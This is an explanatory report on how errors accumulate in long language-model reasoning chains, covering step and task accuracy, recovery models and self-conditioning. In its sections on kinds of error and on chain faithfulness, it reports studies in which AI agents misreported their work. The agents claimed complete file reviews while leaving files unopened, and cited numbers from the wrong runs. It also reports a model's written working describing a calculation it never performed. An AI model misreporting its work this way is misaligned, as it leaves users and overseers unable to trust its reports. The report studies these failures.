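# Error accumulation in long language model reasoning and trust in AI-written analyses

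## Reasoning chains, steps and kinds of error

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People now give these models tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, such as doing long calculations, writing software, reviewing whole document collections, and assessing whether a machine or a policy is safe. Because later steps use the results of earlier ones, a small mistake near the beginning can reach the conclusion, and longer tasks have more places for a mistake to occur. Researchers call this problem error accumulation. Long calculations by hand have the same problem, but language models produce their steps in an unusual way, which affects both the mistakes they make and the mistakes a reader can find.

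### From single tokens to agents

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. For each token, the model takes the whole text so far (the user's request and everything it has already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes billions of computations per word. A token normally stays in the text once written, so a wrong number becomes part of the input for every token that follows, along with the facts in the request.

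A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. Writing down intermediate results lets the model use them in later steps, which it cannot do if it answers at once. Users first obtained such chains by asking for them, and developers later trained models, called reasoning models, to produce them by default. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models whose reasoning effort the user can adjust, and makes no claim about whether the models truly think. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models write several hundred reasoning tokens for an easy problem and tens of thousands for a hard one, and its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, reject any request to switch the reasoning off. The company does not return the raw reasoning text, so a customer sees only the answer and any explanation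 that comes with it, which may be much shorter than the chain.

An agent is a model with tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, for example to open a file or run a program. Surrounding software carries out the request and pastes the output into the text, and the model continues from there. The log of tool calls is a record of what the agent did, separate from what the model later writes about it.

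### What counts as a step

In this report, a reasoning chain is a sequence of steps written by a model in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest definitions of how to score one. In its test, the model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. It then receives words from the dictionary, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly, given the state the model had reached. Task accuracy is the share of whole tasks completed correctly. If the total is already off by seven and the model adds the next number correctly, that step counts as correct but the task still fails. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Under the simplest assumptions,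 task accuracy is step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps, though real runs depart from this.

A step has an obvious size in the running-total test and in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks and pegs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the puzzle and counts each move of one disk as a step, so twenty disks need just over a million steps. Even there, the paper assumes the definition of a step in advance and leaves open how to find the best way to divide a task into steps.

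Ordinary written reasoning has no fixed unit that counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists several ways to divide it, including by token, by sentence, by paragraph or by asking a model to do it, and finds no consensus in the literature. The choice of method changes the step count considerably. In a sample of 100 chains, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) counted an average of 111.7 units per chain when splitting by paragraph and 182.3 when splitting by sentence. If a chain of average length contained ten errors, each in a separate unit, its error rate per step would be 9.0% by paragraph and 5.5% by sentence. A rule can also fit one model's formatting better than another's. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), one reasonable rule excluded between 0.0% and 14.0% of steps, depending on which of four models produced them.

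For agents, an analyst may count tool calls or subtasks, or use time instead of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a human expert needs for it, regardless of how long the agent takes. The task must also be a coherent whole, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By METR's measure, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while Sinha and colleagues found that it could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their running total. Neither figure can be converted into the other. An error rate per step can be interpreted only with the study's definition of a step, and rates from different studies cannot be compared directly.

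### A six-step cost estimate

In an invented example, a clinic wants to know the yearly cost of running 20 vaccine freezers. Each draws 150 watts on average, electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, maintenance costs $60 per freezer, and the clinic adds 10% for contingencies. A model calculates the cost in six steps and makes a unit mistake in the second.

| Step | As the model writes it | Correct value |
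|---|---|---|
| 1. Total power | 20 × 150 W = 3,000 W | 3,000 W |
| 2. Conversion to kilowatts | 3,000 W = 30 kW | 3 kW |
| 3. Energy over 8,760 hours | 262,800 kWh | 26,280 kWh |
| 4. Cost of electricity | $52,560 | $5,256 |
| 5. Maintenance added | $53,760 | $6,456 |
| 6. Contingency added | $59,136 | $7,101.60 |

Steps three to six are all correct given the values the model had at that point. Step accuracy is five out of six, or 83%, but the model fails the task. The mistake was a factor of ten, but the final figure is about 8.3 times too high because the total also includes a correct maintenance charge. Someone looking only at the total therefore wouldn't see the factor of ten that might have suggested a misplaced decimal point.

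Now suppose the request also included last year's meter reading for the room, 27,000 kilowatt-hours. The model compares its third result with the reading and finds that the result is nearly ten times as large. It goes back, finds the conversion error, corrects the figure to 3 kW and finishes at $7,101.60. The meter reading helped because it did not depend on step two, whereas rechecking steps three to six would not have exposed the error, since each follows from the one before.

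This second chain still fails under the strict definition of Sinha and colleagues, which counts a task as successful only if the model makes no mistake on the way. *InT* (2026), a study of how to locate the step where a solution goes wrong, counts an error as critical only if nothing later in the chain corrects it, so by that rule the chain has no critical errors. Long chains often mix the two patterns. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a 97-step solution to a mathematics question in which some errors carried through to the final answer, while others did not affect later steps, apparently because the model tried to correct them immediately.

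### Seven kinds of error

The clinic's estimate could go wrong in other ways, and they differ in how much of a trace they leave.

| Kind of error | How it might enter the estimate | Trace in the written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The model uses 250 W where the request gives 150 W | Only beside the request |
| Wrong fact | "A kilowatt is 100 watts" | A visible claim, but the reader must know better |
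| Arithmetic slip | 3 × 8,760 = 28,260 | Yes, if the model shows the calculation |
| Lost intermediate result | Step six starts from $5,256 and drops the maintenance | Yes, on comparing the steps |
| Invalid inference | "The price per unit fell, so the bill must fall" | Yes, for a reader who follows the argument |
| Specification error | The clinic wanted the purchase price included | None: every step is right |
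| Misreported result | The summary calls $7,101.60 the electricity bill | None in the summary; only beside the chain or the log |

The boundaries between kinds of error are not sharp. *VideoMathQA* (2025), a test of mathematics in videos, classes unit conversion errors as computational, while *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) treats the misinterpretation of units as a false premise. The line "3,000 W = 30 kW" fits either category, because it could come from a mistake in division or from a wrong belief about kilowatts, and the text does not show which.

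Arithmetic slips are the easiest to find, because a program can redo any calculation that the model displays. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built such a program for engineering problems. For instance, it flags a step that calculates 0.92979 to the power of two thirds as 0.95300, because the correct value is 0.95263. An expert ruled on 189 of its flags and judged 171 to be real slips. Misstated rules were harder to catch. The researchers took 60 sound solutions and misstated a criterion, rule or formula in each without changing any digits. Their programmed checks caught none of these errors, and none of the four AI models they tried as judges labelled more than about a third of them as errors.

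Lost results are also visible in the text, but the original result and the step that misuses it may be several pages apart. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) lists the misuse of a previously computed value as a separate defect. To detect a misreading, a reader needs the source document. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) sorted tens of thousands of flawed steps in answers about given texts, and several of their categories are kinds of misreading: attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, contradicting an explicit statement, and declaring information missing when it is there.

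Specification errors are correct work on the wrong question, data, definition or assumption. They do real damage in quantitative analyses, and checking the steps cannot reveal them. Finding misreported results requires comparing the report with the record of the work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported claims gave a number that was in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A simple check for whether the number appeared anywhere in the agent's output accepted 87–95% of these. Agents also misreport what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared final reports with the log of tool calls in 1,140 file reviews. In 67.9% of the runs,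 the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

The most common kind of error depends heavily on the task. Pham and colleagues found that at least 97% of errors involved mishandled evidence on questions that required linking facts across several passages, while at least 98% were failures of reasoning on logic questions from standardised exams. Gull and colleagues had experts read 137 wrong engineering answers, and the experts found that calculation slips were the most common category for all four models examined. A breakdown of errors by kind may therefore reflect the questions as much as the model.

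### Correct answers and correct chains

In another version of the clinic's case, the supplier caps the yearly electricity charge at $5,000. The mistaken $52,560 and the correct $5,256 both become $5,000, so both chains end at $6,820. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) describes a similar case from a test. A model computed 26,047 instead of 25,913, but a later step took the smaller of a very large number and −69, so the final answer was still correct. The model received full marks for the answer and 0.6 for the steps.

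Chains with a faulty step reach the correct answer often enough to matter. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step did so. That set includes only chains on which AI judges had disagreed, so the ordinary rate may be quite different. On engineering problems, Gull and colleagues found a flagged calculation in 0.6% of one model's correct answers and 23.2% of another's, though the second model showed about three times as many calculations per answer, so there was more to flag. Most errors in correct answers to these problems are minor. Experts marked 178 wrong steps in correct solutions by an earlier group of models, and 175 of them were calculation slips. Wrong answers can also contain correct intermediate results. Those from the four weakest models contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solution.

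A correct answer after a wrong step can also mean that the model never used the step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking chains that had led to correct answers, altering one step, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the alteration led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. In the remaining cases, the model either openly corrected the altered step or ignored it without comment. The split between these two is uncertain, because the silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how the researchers worded the instructions to their AI judge. Where human annotators disagreed with the judge, they mostly classed as silent what it had classed as a correction. The researchers inserted these errors themselves,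 and small models may not resemble current ones, but on the easy problems the written numbers evidently had little effect on the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference in terms of two routes that information can take from the request to the answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) holds that a chain should be treated as an explanation only if its steps are causally relevant and the conclusion depends on them. Chains do not always meet these conditions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

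Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its written explanation was the standard method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, its written working included a claim to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead to it. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the cosine example is weaker evidence of a mismatch between explanation and computation than the addition example.

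A reader can still check a written chain as an argument. If the premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion holds however the model arrived at it. Pham and colleagues therefore separate whether the source text supports a step from whether the step reflects the model's own process. Anyone with the source can check the first. But a sentence such as "I ran the calculation twice and the results agreed" describes an event, which a reader can confirm only from the log of tool calls.

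## How small error rates multiply, and when they do not

The clinic's estimate had six steps, and one mistake was enough to make the total wrong. The independent-error model is the simplest way to calculate how this risk grows with the number of steps. It assumes that every step has the same probability of failing, regardless of what happens in the other steps, and that one failure ruins the task.

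### Task accuracy and horizon length

If a language model gets each step right with probability p (the step accuracy), it gets the first two right with probability p × p and all n right with probability pⁿ (the task accuracy). At a step accuracy of 99%, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The horizon length H is the number of steps n at which pⁿ equals the required task accuracy s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999.

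| Step accuracy | Task accuracy over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 90% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 1 step | under 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

On these assumptions, long chains of reasoning are likely to fail, and the number of steps a model can run falls sharply as the required success rate rises. With one error per thousand steps, a model can run about 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, but only about 10 with a 99% chance. Completing a 1,000-step task 99% of the time would require an error rate of no more than about one per 100,000 steps.

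Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. Once step accuracy is high, a small gain lengthens the horizon greatly. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a single-step test but makes the horizon ten times as long. Each doubling of the horizon also needs a smaller gain than the last. Step accuracy must rise from 98.9% to 99.5% to take the 50% horizon from 64 steps to 128, but only from 99.86% to 99.93% to take it from 512 to 1,024. Progress can therefore seem to have almost stopped on short tests while the feasible length of a task keeps doubling.

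### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which build each token on the ones before it, are "doomed". The slides for a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024) describe all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. In tweets reproduced in the Japanese web note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun concedes that training can make e smaller, but maintains that it cannot remove the problem and that the solution is a model that is just as fluent but not autoregressive.

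LeCun has been open about his main assumption, that errors are independent. A later slide, shown in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called this a strong assumption. The interviewer asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth.

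When the formula is applied per token, long outputs require very low error rates. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. To complete a 20,000-token chain correctly half the time, a model could make at most one fatal error per 29,000 tokens or so, on average. Reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of this length, so either their rate of fatal errors is very low or the formula describes them badly. Finding out which requires comparing accuracy at many lengths, because some value of e will fit any accuracy at a single length.

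The formula pⁿ does not require the steps to be independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the chain rule of probability, under which the chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. This holds however closely the steps depend on one another. The product equals pⁿ if those conditional rates all equal p, and it is at least pⁿ if each rate is at least p.

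So the formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout an error-free chain and that no chain recovers from an error. When any error fails the task, a model's behavior after its first error cannot change task accuracy. This includes self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after its own earlier ones. Behavior after the first error matters a great deal once a repaired chain counts as a success.

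### Chains that recover

The writer Gwern rejected the second condition, that errors are permanent, in the discussion under a 2023 forum post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong result and later revise it, so the probability of error rises and falls and need not grow with length. In the clinic's second chain, for example, the model used a meter reading to find its conversion mistake.

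A two-state model shows how much difference recovery could make. At each step, a correct chain goes wrong with probability e and a wrong chain recovers with probability r. If x is the share of chains that are correct, the share after one more step is (1 − e)x + r(1 − x). The share settles when as many chains go wrong as recover, which means ex = r(1 − x), or x = r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, it settles at 0.1/0.11, or 91%. If all chains start correct, 94% are correct after 10 steps, and the share settles at 91% well before step 100. Without recovery, the same error rate would leave 37% of chains correct after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

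Recovery at this rate stops the decline but leaves one chain in eleven wrong. To get 99% of chains right with the same e, r would have to be 0.99, which means the model would repair nearly every error at the next step. With r still at 0.1, e would have to fall to 0.001. The 91% includes chains that made an error and recovered, and the share that never erred is still 0.99ⁿ.

Miranda disputes that errors are independent and that they are permanent, and proposes to test whether this two-state model fits success rates at different lengths better than LeCun's formula does. The proposal concerns systems in which a program checks the model's output, and Miranda has not yet reported results. The closest published test is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured how often a model kept a correct answer and how often it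 fixed a wrong one in a single round of revision, then used the two rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds. Across eight models and eight sets of questions, the measured curves closely matched the predictions. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same level, as their theory predicts. But these were older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and they were revising whole answers, so the result supports the algebra for rounds of revision but does not show whether it holds from step to step inside a reasoning chain.

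The rates e and r are also not fixed traits of a model. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the roles were reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In the recovery model, these rates give a long-run accuracy of 59% for Llama 3.2 and 93% for Mistral. Revision moves accuracy toward its long-run level, so a procedure that helps a weak solver can harm a strong one. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same algebra to teams of agents, treats the long-run level as an extrapolation that is valid only if both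 rates stay fixed from round to round.

A system can also try to stop errors before they enter the chain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that checks each new step and has the model retry if the step is rejected, up to R attempts in total. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt and α the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If these values hold at each step when all earlier steps are correct, the chance of completing N steps with no error is at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ. In the paper's hypothetical example, the check rejects half of all attempts and one accepted step in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, a 100-step chain then succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

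Restarting the whole chain after each failure takes far more computation. If each step is 99% accurate, a 1,000-step chain would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to produce one without errors.

Extra attempts make the procedure less likely to run out of tries, but they don't catch wrong steps that pass the check. For this procedure to guarantee 95% task accuracy, the error rate among accepted steps must be below about 1 in 2,000 for a 100-step chain and 1 in 20,000 for a 1,000-step chain. The chance of success still falls exponentially as the number of steps grows, but how fast it falls now depends on the error rate among accepted steps. Voting on each step also acts on this error rate.

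### Whether imitation fixes the error rate

*Contra LeCun* also quotes a version of the argument that explains why one error might lead to more. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, and each odd token takes it a little further from its training data. In chess analysis, for instance, a model may write that a player has captured the queen when this has not happened, and then choose later moves as if it had. *Contra LeCun* replies that a model only needs to learn to correct small deviations, and that human language may contain enough of the patterns of thought for a model to learn this by imitation. It describes this reply as speculative.

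Researchers met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task, such as driving a car, by copying an expert. The standard analysis assumes that the program has some average error per step. A longer task gives the program more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil every step after it, so the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

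Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this growth is avoidable, and so reject the assumption of a fixed error per step. They analyse the training objective that language models use and bound the copy's error over a whole demonstration. The number of demonstrations needed does not grow with task length if the total reward stays on a fixed scale, the program can represent the expert exactly, and it uses the same parameters at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer tasks. Simplified tests on language generation gave broadly similar but less clear results.

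The proof by Foster and colleagues assumes that the model can exactly represent the process that produces the text it imitates. Rohatgi and Block (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They find that any objective in the style of next-token prediction can then fall short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. No one has shown that the assumption holds for language models and human text. The proof therefore refutes the claim that imitation must accumulate errors, but it does not show that real models avoid accumulating them.

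### Steps that matter more than others

LeCun's formula also gives every token the same error rate. In the clinic's line "3,000 W = 30 kW", the result depends on the number 30, while the "kW" after it is nearly automatic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects both equal rates and independence. It divides the n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and ordinary tokens, which the surrounding text largely determines. The chance of a correct output is then roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_ord)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_ord are the two error rates. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the ordinary ones never fail, the output is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had the 1% rate.

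Success at greater lengths depends on how k grows with n. If a task needs only 50 key decisions, however long the output, success stays at 61%. If k grows as the square root of n, success falls more slowly than exponentially, and if k grows as the logarithm of n, it falls more slowly still. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, success still falls exponentially, though at a lower rate. An output of 10,000 tokens then contains 900 key tokens and succeeds 0.012% of the time.

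The evidence for the model supports its division of tokens better than its claim to avoid exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and other work that found shares of 5% to 10%. If the share stays the same as the text gets longer, k grows in proportion to n and the exponential decay remains. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slower growth in k only as a hypothesis.

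Tokens that depend on distant context also do not necessarily have a high error rate, and the ordinary tokens have to be almost perfect. In the 10,000-token output, an error rate of 0.01% among the 9,100 ordinary tokens would by itself reduce success to 40%. The researchers acknowledge that no one has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so they argue for their curves from separate findings instead of fitting them to data.

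*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also ties error accumulation to how far dependencies reach. It derives an upper bound on accumulated error for outputs whose tokens depend mainly on nearby tokens, and a lower bound for outputs with dependencies throughout the text. On this theory, errors accumulate differently on different tasks. Majumdar gives computer code as an example of the first type, which is debatable because a line of code often relies on a definition hundreds of lines earlier.

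A model can also fail at a single hard step even if it handles all the others. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) object that the compounding argument assumes training has produced an accurate predictor with a small e. If it has, they point out, added software could detect errors and backtrack to correct them. They are more concerned that training may fail to produce such a predictor.

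They demonstrate this with a map on which several paths leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. During training, the model is given the correct path up to each point, so it can predict most later points by following the one available connection. It never learns to choose the first turn, which requires looking ahead. A model that picks at random among five paths succeeds a fifth of the time, however long the paths are, so using the formula pⁿ would wrongly attribute its failures to errors that accumulate slowly.

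### Errors that grow or shrink

In a quantitative analysis, a result can be slightly off rather than just right or wrong, and later steps can enlarge or reduce the error. Suppose each step multiplies the error it receives by L and adds a new error d. The error is d after one step, d + Ld after two, and d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) after n. This is a geometric series that sums to d(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or nd when L is 1.

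| Error after n steps, with d = 1% | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6.5% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 steps | 9.6% | 30% | 164% |
| 60 steps | 9.98% | 60% | 3,035% |

With L below 1, the total never exceeds d/(1 − L), here 10%, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. With L above 1, the earliest errors eventually contribute the most to the total. These totals assume that all errors have the same sign. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and with L = 1 their typical total after 30 steps is about 5.5% instead of 30%.

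The operations in a calculation determine L. Taking a square root roughly halves a small percentage error. Subtracting two similar numbers magnifies it: if the correct calculation is 100 − 95 = 5, a 1% error in the 100 turns the answer into 6, which is 20% too high. Adding a correct positive amount reduces the percentage error, as the clinic's maintenance charge did. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same recursion to reasoning in general. It notes that checks and feedback can reduce particular kinds of failure, but that the results it cites do not establish that errors shrink in reasoning as a whole.

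In October 2026, Li, Duan and colleagues estimated error amplification inside real models in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how strongly a small change in one step alters each later step. Their measure, the spectral norm of the Jacobian, is the largest factor by which a step can multiply the size of such a change. They multiplied these factors along every route from an early step to the last one and added up the products. If each step depends only on the one before it, with the same factor L, the total is the geometric series above. From the total they derived an upper limit on how much worse a model does when it continues from its own steps instead of from correct ones.

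They tested the limit on three small models (one to two billion parameters) trained to carry out standard procedures on networks of ten points, such as finding the shortest route. As chains grew from one step to six, the measured gap and the calculated limit both rose steeply. The limit was about eight times the gap for Qwen-1.5B, but 100,000 to a million times the gap for the other two models. It is therefore useful for comparing training methods on one model, but too loose to predict the actual error. The method also assumes small changes, which excludes errors such as writing 30 for 3.

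Li and colleagues then trained models to amplify errors less. They removed some intermediate steps from the training examples and rounded the models' weights to a few bits during training. Both changes made single steps less accurate, but they reduced amplification by more than they reduced accuracy. On seven tasks, the method beat the best of five alternatives by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points. On inputs 10% longer than those in training, it was still ahead on every task, but its accuracy on Dijkstra's shortest-route procedure fell from 76.2% to 44.3%. On inputs 20% longer, every method scored below 25% on the five network tasks.

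## How step accuracy changes during a long run

The formula pⁿ assumes that a model is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Repeating the same easy step many times tests this better than ordinary problems do, because the last steps of a proof or a cost estimate may be harder than the early ones.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total test, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, to isolate execution, which means carrying out an existing plan. In the basic version, the model gets one word per turn and replies with only the new total. The dictionary of words and numbers supplies all the knowledge the task needs, and the sequence of words supplies the plan.

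The researchers tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each model 100 times without letting it reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Replies in the wrong format also counted as errors, but at around 10% for most models, they were not the main cause of the decline.

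Accuracy on single turns also fell during the run. This measure ignores errors left over from earlier turns, so the models were making new mistakes more often over time. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, but even models that did well over 100 turns got worse when the run continued.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Over long runs, the models stayed near perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of unrelated numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The errors therefore come mainly from having to keep a value up to date while doing something else.

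### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy could fall during a long run because the text grows or because the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared answers in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no planted errors, any drop since turn 1 must come from the length of the text. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to the errors, because the length has not changed.

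The models tested did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. The more errors it contained, the worse they did, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to it. This may be because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples in the request. Larger models are better at finding likely continuations, so size alone may not help.

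However, self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, because under strict scoring a run fails at its first mistake. The early failure must come from the model's basic error rate and the increasing length of the text.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent can also make mistakes throughout a run because it has no idea how to do the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rates as moderate the published evidence that errors make later errors more likely. It warns that task difficulty may explain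 part of the effect, except in studies that plant errors or use a natural experiment.

### What thinking changes

The Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, where they write a chain of thought before each answer. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The other possible cause is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so those turns have less influence on each new one. When the researchers read the models' thinking, they found no references to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

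Another of the researchers' experiments supports the same conclusion. They gave Gemma3-12B, without thinking, only the most recent turns, and its accuracy improved as they shortened this window. However, Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned. That result does not show which explanation is right, because these models lacked the special training and also had their old reasoning left in the text. The researchers had to leave it there because otherwise the models stopped reasoning after a few turns.

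Hiding old turns works here because the last total contains everything the next step needs. But in the clinic's estimate, a model given only the latest line would no longer have the number of freezers when it had to add maintenance. Asking the model to recheck its previous total before each step worked less well. Gemma3 improved at first, but the extra text filled its context window (the most text a model can take in at once) sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

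Thinking also lets a model do far more steps in one turn. The researchers gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words. The table gives the results for four thinking models from 2025 and the error rate that would produce each result under the independent-error model.

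| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These rates count only errors that remained in the answer, since a thinking model may correct a mistake before it replies. They come from only 20 to 50 runs per model, and all four models are now more than a year old. A model could also in principle learn to add a list all at once rather than in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are believed to require more sequential work. The pattern was the same. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed much longer chains with it.

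### Errors that persist without multiplying

A wrong value can stay in a chain for hundreds of steps even if the model never makes another mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or instead report that the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately by its hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. This is more informative than task accuracy here because the share of error-free runs falls over time even if the steps never get harder.

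The running count was correct on all 8,000 lines of 20 runs. Serval then introduced an error by adding 10 to one count at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, though every later step was correct given that number, as in the clinic's first chain. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct number within two steps in every run. As with the clinic's meter reading, the correction came from information that did not depend on the mistake.

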